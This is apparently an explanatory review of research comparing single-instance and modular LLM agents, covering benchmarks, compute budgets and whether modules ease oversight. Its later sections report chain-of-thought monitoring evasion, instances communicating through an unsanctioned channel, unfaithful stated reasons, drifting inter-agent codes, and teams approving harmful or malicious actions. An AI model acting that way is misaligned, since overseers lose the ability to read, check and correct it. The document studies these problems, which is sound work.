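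OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens, after OpenAI fixed two problems with the official setup. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness had also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI gives only a combined figure for the two fixes, so the share due to each is unclear.

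Astra played as a single-instance agent with both harnesses, so this comparison tests context management, not division into modules. But a modular design also changes what the model reads at each call. If a modular agent has a good shared store and is compared with a single instance that keeps losing its history, better memory alone could explain a large difference in their scores.

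## One instance or several: what controlled comparisons show

Many reports of large gains from dividing an agent's work come from comparisons in which the modules together write more text than the single instance. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue that unequal computation explains much of the reported advantage. They give a mathematical reason to expect a single instance to do at least as well, then test that expectation with fixed computation budgets.

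### The data-processing argument

Let Y be the right answer to a question, C everything that a single instance can read, and M the messages that modules write after reading C. The *mutual information* I(Y;C) measures how much reading C reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose each of the server's four remedies is equally likely to be the best one, so there are two bits of uncertainty. If the full context identifies the best remedy, I(Y;C) is two bits. If a module's summary rules out two remedies and leaves the other two equally likely, I(Y;M) is only one bit.

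The argument has three steps:

1. The modules compute M from C, so M depends on the answer only through C. Someone who has read C learns nothing more about Y from M.
2. A theorem called the *data processing inequality* then gives I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). Processing a text can lose information about the answer, but it cannot add any.
3. Let Pₑ(X) be the lowest error rate that any reader of X could achieve. A reader of C could write M itself, by the same procedure as the modules, and then answer as the best reader of M would. It would make exactly the same errors. The best method for reading C is therefore at least as good, and Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

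The proof is sound, but it applies to an ideal reader, and real models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃. C̃ and M both come from C, and no theorem determines which keeps more information. An instance with 80,000 tokens of server logs in its context may overlook the one line that matters. A helper that reads only the 2,000 tokens around that line may report it, and its short message would then be more useful than the long context.

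The first step also fails if modules gather different evidence. If one module searches the logs while another asks the accounts department which records it needs, their messages contain facts that were never in C, so I(Y;M) can be larger than I(Y;C). A single instance could restore the inequality by making the same enquiries itself, but only if everything it found fitted in its context.

The inequality also does not imply any loss if the module that answers reads both the messages and the original context. Giving every module the user's full question takes little extra compute when the question is short.

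A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. A model computes its reasoning steps from its context, so by the same inequality they add no information about the answer. Yet writing them out greatly improves the answers of real models. The theorem therefore explains why passing messages can lose information, but only experiments can show whether a real model with limited computation performs better with one context or several.

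### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela used two question sets, FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue, that require a chain of facts, such as finding an author's birthplace and then that town's mayor in a certain year. They tested two open models, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and also Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They gave each design the same limit on thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers.

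The single instance could use the whole budget in one call, while the other designs divided it. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into ordered steps, a worker handled each step and passed its result on, and an aggregator wrote the answer. The parallel design had a fact extractor, a skeptic and two solvers. In the debate design, two instances answered and then criticised each other. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the four models and both tests.

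| Thinking tokens allowed | One instance | Sequential steps | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no design produced useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upward, the single instance had the best average, but its lead over parallel roles shrank from nearly four points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. With a large budget, parallel roles and debate did almost as well as the single instance on these questions, while the sequential design stayed about four points behind.

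Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on MuSiQue, where debate scored 47.0 percent and the single instance 41.9 percent with 5,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela then instructed the single instance to list the question's ambiguities and weigh different interpretations before answering, which raised its score to 45.5 percent and closed most of the gap. That instruction takes far less work to develop than a debate.

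The budgets were upper limits, and the designs used different numbers of tokens. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini Flash averaged 217 to 286 tokens as a single instance and 483 to 565 in the sequential design, depending on which design answered correctly. The single instance did better with about half as many reasoning tokens, although Gemini's token counts are approximate.

The two designs also solved partly different questions. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini Flash answered 265 correctly with both designs, 124 only as a single instance and 72 only in the sequential design. A perfect judge choosing between the two answers would have been right on 461 questions, or 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for the single instance alone, but this would require running both designs. When only the sequential design was right, its reasoning had covered about twice as many people, places and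 things. When only the sequential design was wrong, it had often drifted from the question, and in 23 cases it found the right answer but failed to submit it.

To test the effect of imperfect reading, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. The sequential design overtook the single instance when they replaced 70 percent of the tokens with blanks or random words, but not when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. An agent's crowded context is probably more like the text with added sentences. The modules also had to work from the damaged text, so the theorem still favored an ideal single reader, and the result shows how far real readers can be from ideal. None of these experiments involved tools or new evidence, the conditions under which the argument for one context is weakest.

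### Five designs on six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that use tools. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One design was a single agent. In the "independent" design, several agents worked alone and the program joined their outputs without comparing them. The "centralised" design had an orchestrator that assigned and checked work, while the "decentralised" design let all the agents debate. The "hybrid" design had an orchestrator but also let agents send some messages directly to each other.

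The table gives each design's change relative to the single agent's average score. On the finance tasks, for example, the score rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
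| Office tasks with 16 tools (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The decentralised design did best on the web and office tasks, with gains of 9.2 and 5.6 percent. Using several agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent across all the benchmarks and designs.

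Records of individual runs suggest why the results for finance and crafting differed so much. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and made the wall. The centralised design assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. On a finance question, by contrast, one agent could read the news about a merger while others studied company filings and the effects on operations, and none of them had to wait for the others.

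The independent design gained 57 percent on finance even though its workers did not communicate. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from searching more widely, with coordination adding a smaller amount. A single agent with time for more searches might have gained part of the same benefit. Kim and colleagues limited each design to the same total number of iterations, but the single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centralised design 27.7, as Yang and Shi (2026) note in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*

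### The 45 percent rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results and derived a rule of thumb from it. Adding agents tends to help if a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45 percent of the tasks, and tends to hurt if it succeeds on more. Let P be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. In the fitted model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

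0.040 − 0.236P

This expression equals zero at P = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45 percent. A plausible reason is that a strong single agent leaves few errors to correct, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone means the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Yang and Shi add that the 0.236 term is no longer statistically significant under a correction that Kim and colleagues used for related results.

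The full model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37 percent of the variation among results it was not fitted to. A simpler version, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinated added very little. The full model correctly predicted the best design for 87 percent of the held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same benchmarks, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model would do on a new kind of task.

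Kim and colleagues also used the text the agents produced to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent set at 1, error amplification was 17.2 in the independent design and 4.4 in the centralised one, where an orchestrator checked the results. Failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as a single agent's, and could not have been 17 times as high because single agents already failed about half the tasks. In the fitted model, error amplification had no significant effect on performance.

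The evidence on tools is mixed as well. In the fitted model, having many tools is associated with higher coordination overhead, yet the decentralised design gained slightly on the office tasks, which had the most tools. The paper also gives two conflicting scores for the hybrid design on those tasks, about 62 percent and 21 percent. The two benchmarks that Kim and colleagues added last, for software repair and the command line, used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences on them mean little.

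### Larger teams of one model

The simplest controlled comparison varies only the number of instances. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) built teams of one to eight copies of the same Llama or Qwen model, each given its own personality, beliefs and expertise. The copies spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole discussion so far, and then the first copy wrote the answer.

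Teams of the smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, did worse than one copy. For models with around 70 billion weights, accuracy tended to rise at first and then fall as the team grew. On logical questions, one Llama team of eight scored 27 points lower than a single copy.

Longer discussions also mean longer contexts, which could explain the decline. Li and colleagues therefore padded every discussion to the same length with neutral text. On questions about abstract algebra, Qwen's accuracy still rose from 60.8 percent with two copies to 72.6 with four, then fell to 64.7 with eight. This suggests that the discussion itself contributed to the decline. However, each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times, so the fall from four copies to eight was a difference of four answers out of 51.

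The larger teams used more computation and still tended to do worse. If every speaker reads all the earlier messages, a team that produces N messages has read N(N + 1)/2 by the time it has written its answer. Four copies produce 12 messages and read 78, while eight copies produce 24 and read 300, almost four times as many.

Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams with more useful roles on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. The three-agent team had a solver, a tester that could send work back, and a summariser. The five-agent team added an explorer and an approver, and the seven-agent team also split the solver's work into planning, execution and refinement. Every agent finished its turn by posting a summary to a shared chat.

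| Agents | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | Output tokens with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% | 1× |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% | about 2× |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% | about 2.4× |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% | about 4.2× |

GPT-5-mini gained five points from a team of five, while the weaker GPT-5-nano gained almost nothing. Time limits caused part of the decline at seven agents. GPT-5-mini exceeded them about 3 times per run when working alone and 50 times in the largest team. The tester also asked for fewer revisions than its role suggests, sending nothing back in 72 percent of the three-agent team's runs with GPT-5-mini.

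Sander and colleagues did not match the token budgets, so a single agent with twice the tokens might have made the same gain. They also ran the five-agent team with GPT-5.3-Codex, a much stronger model, and it solved 71.5 percent of the tasks. The benchmark's public ranking puts that score at about average for agents built on the same model. They did not test a single agent with GPT-5.3-Codex, so the score does not show whether the team helped.

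### Agents that serve customers

Yang and Shi tested the 45 percent rule on customer service using τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telephone company. The agent has to follow a written policy, and it succeeds if the company's records or the customer's telephone end up in the right state. They compared the benchmark's standard single agent with a modular one built from the same model. In the modular agent, an orchestrator planned and spoke to the customer, a second module read and changed the database, and a third advised on policy.

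This study has the strictest budget of those described here. In each conversation, all the modules shared one limit on output tokens, including hidden reasoning. The limit was four times what the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile), and the conversation ended if the modules reached it.

About 7,950 conversations yielded 13 comparisons that met the study's basic technical checks. The modular agent did worse in 12 and tied in one. The average difference in the 12 comparisons used for the main analysis was −28 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −44 to −12. The worst result was with Gemini 3 Flash on the telephone tasks, where success fell from 91.3 to 10.7 percent. Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of the average loss.

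In two comparisons the single agent scored clearly below 45 percent, so according to the rule, modules should have helped. Instead, they lowered success by 13 points in the first and 22 points in the second. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the 13-point loss shrank to 10 points. The 22-point loss disappeared, but the modular agent used 5.5 times as many output tokens as the single agent to reach the same score.

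However, only the database module could see the exact names and formats of the tools, so the orchestrator often requested operations that did not exist. The database module executed only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written, while Yang and Shi had set a minimum of 90 percent in advance. Showing the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised the share to 72 percent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix. Its results therefore apply to a modular agent with a known design fault.

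In three of the comparisons, Yang and Shi added another control in which one instance planned each action and then reviewed it, in a single context and with the same token limit as the modular agent. This helps separate the effect of dividing the work from that of planning and reviewing.

| Task and model | Standard single agent | Plan and review in one context | Three modules |
|---|---|---|---|
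| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Telephone, GPT-5-nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
| Telephone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |

On the telephone tasks, most of the damage appeared only when separate instances carried out the steps. But the separate planner, unlike the one in the single context, could not see the tool descriptions, which may explain part of the difference.

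Dividing the agent into modules did not clearly reduce wrongful changes to the database, although checking is the usual reason for adding modules. Wrongful changes fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, a difference that chance could explain. The agent failed to make a required change in 268 cases, up from 126.

Yang and Shi could not determine whether division hurts strong models more than weak ones. Plotting the gain from division against the single agent's own score is misleading, because luck that raises the score also shrinks the apparent gain. If the true slope is β, and real differences in ability make up a fraction λ of the variance in the scores, the plotted slope will be λβ − (1 − λ). With λ = 0.9 and no true relationship (β = 0), it would still be −0.1. Yang and Shi avoided this bias by measuring each model's ability on the other two kinds of customer service. The resulting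 slope was −0.41, with a confidence interval from −1.51 to +0.68, too wide to establish whether the true slope is negative or positive.

When a different model simulated the airline's customer, the tie with GPT-5-nano became a ten-point gain for the modules. This is the only clear benefit in the study, and it was one of many tests.

### What the extra tokens buy

These studies differ in what they hold equal, and that choice affects the outcome. If the six calls of the original server agent each read a 5,000-token description of the server, the agent reads 30,000 tokens of description, while a single instance reads 5,000. Matching output tokens ignores that difference, and matching total tokens mostly penalises the modules for rereading. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so Yang and Shi matched output tokens and reported the cost in money separately.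 Including the simulated customer, their modular agent cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much as the single one.

Anthropic described its large research system in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). Tran and Kiela cite the article for the view that much of the advantage of several agents comes from additional computation, and Kim and colleagues cite its figure of 15 times more tokens. Neither group says what Anthropic compared the system with. A chatbot that answers one question uses far fewer tokens than a single agent that searches the web, so dividing the work among several agents does not necessarily multiply token use by 15.

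Even a large increase in token use can be worthwhile. Suppose an agent uses 15 times as many tokens and raises success from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, the same gain the centralised design achieved on finance. It then uses about 8.3 times as many tokens per solved task, which is acceptable for a report on a merger but wasteful for an airline refund. Workers that run in parallel may also finish sooner, a benefit that token counts don't measure.

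The developer should also compare a team with other ways of using the same tokens. Yang and Shi cite work by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) in which automatically designed teams cost up to ten times as much as taking the most common of five answers from one model, and mostly did worse. The exception was a difficult set of mathematics questions.

### The bitter lesson again

The six-module planner lost its advantage over single models about a year after it appeared, once developers had trained models to reason at length. Sceptics could see this as an example of the bitter lesson, with training replacing hand-designed structure. On that view, any division of work that compensates for a model's weakness will become obsolete when the weakness disappears.

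Drexler replied in *Role Architectures* that the lesson applies to the design of networks, not to their use. He expects workflows to remain useful because problems have their own structure and people want solutions they can follow.

However, even a workflow that is only a way of applying a model can become obsolete, as the six-module planner for GPT-4 did. Tran and Kiela also tested several generations of Gemini on MuSiQue without a limit on thinking. Both designs improved with newer models, and the sequential one never gained a consistent lead.

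Progress could also make dividing a task more useful. The small models in the experiments by Li and by Sander and their colleagues were too weak to benefit from dividing the work, and a better model may write clearer instructions and catch more of the other instances' errors. Developers can also train an orchestrator to decide when to divide a task, as Nielsen and colleagues did with the Conductor. The bitter lesson would then favor divisions that a model has learned to choose over those fixed by hand.

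Some reasons for dividing work do not depend on a model's weaknesses. Better reasoning does not bring records from forty servers into one context or stop an instance with permission to delete files from deleting the wrong one. Drexler's reply is strongest where work is divided for such reasons.

### Which tasks to divide

Suppose a company's storage costs have doubled, and an agent must examine forty servers to find out why. Each server's logs could fill a context, and the findings on one rarely affect how to search another. Helpers can read the logs separately and each return a short list of the largest changes, with file names as evidence. An orchestrator can then check those files. Dividing the work suits this task because the searches can run in parallel, the evidence is more than one context can hold, the reports are short, and the orchestrator can check them quickly. Several of these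 conditions also favored division in the finance tasks.

Freeing space on one server without taking the site down is a poor task to split among several instances. The right second command depends on the result of the first, and the relevant facts fit easily in one context. Dividing the work would mean describing the disk's state again at every step, which is close to what happened in Minecraft. Nobody can divide a conversation with a customer in advance either, because the customer supplies the facts one at a time.

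A high success rate with one instance is another reason not to divide the task, even if 45 percent is too precise a cutoff. A low rate is not enough to justify dividing it, since the model may be too weak to coordinate or may lack a fact that its copies would also lack. The developer should read some of the failures first. Helpers with separate contexts might help if the instance overlooked evidence in a crowded context or stopped searching too soon, but if it misunderstood the question, they will probably misunderstand it too.

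Before building the modules, the developer can test one instance that carries out the same steps in one context, with the same tools and token limit. Yang and Shi's version of this test cost about $45 for 450 conversations.

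## Whether separate modules make an agent easier to oversee

If people can supervise a modular agent more easily than a single instance, it could be worth building even if it scores no better. To supervise an agent, people must be able to find out what it is about to do and why, and stop or correct it in time. Drexler's main argument for dividing an agent was that division makes supervision easier. In 2023 the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini went further and argued that agents built around language models would greatly reduce the risk of people losing control of AI.

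The case has four parts:

- The agent's goal is a sentence that people can read and change. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put most weight on this, and Herd makes a similar argument.
- The modules exchange text, so a person or another program can read a plan before the agent carries it out. All of these writers rely on this.
- Each module has a short task and limited powers, which leaves it little room to pursue a plan of its own. This is mainly Drexler's contribution.
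- Developers can inspect, edit or replace one module without rebuilding the rest. Proponents of "safety-first cognitive architectures", designs meant to stay safe even if the agent becomes a general AI, emphasise this.

### How much risk might disappear

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk that general AI leads to catastrophe. He divided the path to catastrophe into a series of claims and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the probabilities gives the overall risk. The table shows his figures for the four claims about general AI once it exists, and two revised sets of figures.

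| Claim | Carlsmith | Smaller revision | Larger revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building general AI that does not seek power is much harder than building equally capable AI that does | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Some of these systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| Their power grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
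| Overall risk | about 10% | about 1.9% | about 0.05% |

The smaller revision cuts the overall risk to about a fifth of its original value, and the larger one to about a two-hundredth. Both are illustrations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judged that language agents would reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second moderately, then tried two interpretations of those words. The table therefore shows how much the risk would fall if the design were safer by those amounts, but doesn't measure how safe the design is. The revisions also assume that developers will widely use such agents.

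### Goals in plain language

Developers traditionally gave an AI system its goal as a mathematical reward, which is easy to get wrong. In one experiment, a robot was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but researchers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the red brick over instead. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests where keys were scarce was moved to a place with many keys and few chests, and it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent would avoid both mistakes, because its user can write "put the red brick on top of the blue one" and the model can infer that flipping the brick doesn't count, just as it can infer that extra keys are useless.

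Herd adds that a written goal can combine several aims, including a willingness to accept correction, and that the agent can weigh them against each other in text. He notes that these aims can conflict. An agent instructed never to change its goals might resist a user who wants to change them.

Today's language models follow written instructions well enough to support the claim that stating a goal in English is easier than designing a reward. But training can also steer the agent. If a developer trains all the server agent's modules together and rewards them for gigabytes freed per minute, the proposer may learn to suggest mostly deletions, and the forecaster may learn to understate the side effects. The goal file would still read "Free some space without taking the site down", but editing it might change little, because the preference for fast deletion would be in the weights. A reader of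 one early proposal warned that training a whole agent end to end could move its goals into the language model. The agent might then perform better but be harder to understand.

The proposal's author replied that the proposal had not included such training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave a similar answer when a reader pointed out that developers already train models on long, agent-like tasks. They claim only that some language agents are safer than the alternatives, so an unsafe way of building one does not refute that claim. They also argued that a model with goals of its own would find it hard to take over the agent around it. The model would have to work out from a prompt such as "rate the importance of these sentences" that it was part of an agent, then devise a plan and store it where later calls could find it but overseers could not.

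The first of those obstacles seems smaller than it did in 2023. System prompts now routinely describe the agent and the module's role in it, and developers train orchestrators such as the Conductor to direct other instances. The need to store the plan is still an obstacle, because an instance starts with only the memory that the scaffold supplies.

There is little direct evidence on whether joint training moves goals into the modules. One hint is that the planning system Zhang and colleagues trained sometimes succeeded by solving a different problem from the one originally stated, but they did not test whether the model had acquired a new goal.

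### Whether the messages stay readable

Training can also change the language that modules use with each other. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language and were then trained on a reward that depended only on task success. Their messages remained useful to them but drifted away from ordinary language. Extra constraints on grammar and meaning can limit this drift.

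*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) notes that attempts to translate such private codes back into English are still unreliable. It proposes testing whether agents apply a term the same way to the same events, and letting them reason only with terms that pass. This reduced disagreements by 72 to 96 percent in simulations and by 51 percent with trained language models. However, the test measures agreement between agents, and two agents can agree on a meaning that a human reader would not guess.

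Developers may also choose to have modules communicate without text. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) treats text as a limitation because turning internal states into words can lose information and makes it harder to train reasoning and communication together. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), passing internal states between different models gave more accurate answers than passing text. This was true for every pair of models on all three main benchmarks, and the method used less estimated computation.

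Other results are less favorable to exchanging internal states directly. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which internal states did as well as text but never better, and reports that deployed systems of this kind still communicate only in text. Unless exchanging internal states becomes reliably better, a developer who requires readable messages may lose little performance.

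### Reasons that the messages leave out

A message in plain English can still omit the reason for a decision. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points to evidence that an agent's written plan, or its explanation for using a tool, may be a plausible justification that had no effect on the result. If the server's forecaster writes that deleting a folder will do no harm, an overseer can see that the chooser relied on this sentence, but can't tell from it whether the forecaster considered who uses the folder.

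Turpin and colleagues put a hint about the answer, such as the user's own guess, into a prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent would not receive biased prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply is weak for a modular agent, because its modules constantly read each other's conclusions. Pavlíček and colleagues hid the proposers' positions from their auditor for this reason.

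Their more general reply is that nobody can follow the neurons behind a colleague's decision either, yet others can usually predict what the colleague will do from their stated beliefs and plans. This standard is reasonable, but it requires a model's stated reasons to match its later behavior, which developers have to check for each model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026, reported that GPT-6 Astra was less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report on Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes this as a decrease in the incriminating information about misbehavior in the model's written chain of thought. The report calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

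OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and says it saw no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol did. But if the system that raised those flags relied on the chain of thought, part of the drop could come from Astra revealing less there.

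The statement concerns reasoning inside one instance, so it does not show that messages between modules have become less readable. A modular agent still has to put whatever the next module needs into text. But the statement weakens the stronger claim that an overseer can read the agent's thinking. OpenAI also suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Dividing an agent's work into small jobs could create more such tasks, although nobody in these studies tested Astra that way.

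The trend may continue for reasons unrelated to modules. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models reasoned entirely in a form people could not read.

### Short tasks and limited powers

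Drexler's short episodes restrict what any one instance can do, and proponents of safety-first architectures would also limit each module's computing time, knowledge and ability to act. These limits are the part of the argument with the firmest technical basis, because the scaffold's code can enforce them.

Isolation still depends on the surrounding software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that instances meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned channel. A developer therefore has to test the separation instead of inferring it from the design.

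Limiting a module's own actions also does not limit its influence on other modules. A forecaster without permission to delete anything can still cause a deletion by giving the chooser a false report. A module with a narrow task may also have too little information about the overall task to recognize that the result will be harmful. In two recent sets of experiments, this lack of information contributed to worse behavior.

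### Well-behaved instances in a badly behaved team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of instances with single instances of the same model on twelve tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. Ten of the tasks ask for a consulting proposal and are based on cases in which US federal agencies took action against companies. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its market presence and profit margins, an aim that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending.

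Each member of a team had a role, such as research director or cost analyst, and the members emailed each other. The single instance received the same list of roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing its proposal, so naming the roles does not explain the difference between the two designs. Another model then graded each proposal for business value and ethics, using the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

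With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business value, but the single instance scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. Some of that gap came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores and were more common when the model worked alone. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals also favored the single instance on ethics, giving its proposals an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' proposals.

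The emails suggest how this happened. Members with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those doing financial projections or web searches did their tasks without considering those concerns. Some members ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the colleagues who had raised them. In a software task, one instance proposed a news recommendation method that maximised misinformation. The instance whose approval was needed had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the proposal without comment.

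The gap depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks (on a scale from 0 to 1) and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both designs, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the teamwork instructions.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found no clear trend across five Claude models to suggest that better models will solve the problem. All four researchers had also worked on the earlier experiments, and they reused some of the same data, so this is more a follow-up than an independent replication.

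One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single instance did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders that used the same model and could not message each other. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

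No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even without treating anyone unnecessarily. Staying within the budget would allow only 14 treatments, so the program would miss at least half the cases.

The gap between teams and single instances was largest for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model. Its teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than its single instances' programs did, so the teams' programs must have missed more than half the cases on average. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behavior from tests of a single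 instance or from the team's behavior on another task.

These scores measure how an agent balanced two conflicting instructions. A team that missed more patients also came closer to its budget, so it was not simply disobeying. But the results are a problem for the argument about plain-language goals, because both goals were explicit, with exact numbers, and the same model still weighed them differently when it worked as a team.

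*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that models which refused harmful requests when working alone could make malicious tool calls when one instance delegated work to others. It attributes this partly to a diffusion of responsibility.

### Assigning responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues tested several remedies. Requiring other coders or separate reviewers to approve each coder's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This is evidence against relying on internal review alone. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

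To find out why, they had another model read every instance's transcript and record whether any instance had tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. They then compared runs in which the agents had behaved alike in these respects. If the team did worse mainly because no instance took responsibility for the whole, most of the gap should disappear in this comparison. The table shows how much the safety score on the sepsis task exceeded the ordinary team's, averaged over the five models.

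| Arrangement | Gain in points | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single instance | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Differences in these three behaviors account for most of the single instance's advantage and most of the benefit of a safety lead. The document seems to have worked differently, perhaps by making each coder more cautious. The analysis cannot prove cause and effect, because the researchers did not assign the three behaviors at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviors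 consistently explained part of the gap.

Neither experiment tests Drexler's full proposal, because the teams had no person to compare the plans and choose one, which is an essential part of his design. The experiments do show that he was right to make evaluation a separate part, but also that an evaluator needs a view of the whole and the power to act on it.

### Repairing or replacing a module

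These experiments give some support to the claim that people can correct a modular agent by editing it. Srinivasan and colleagues substantially changed the teams' behavior by rewriting instructions and adding a document, without training any weights. They could also see from the separate transcripts which instance had noticed a problem and what it did next. But several sensible-looking changes failed, so a developer has to retest the whole agent after each change.

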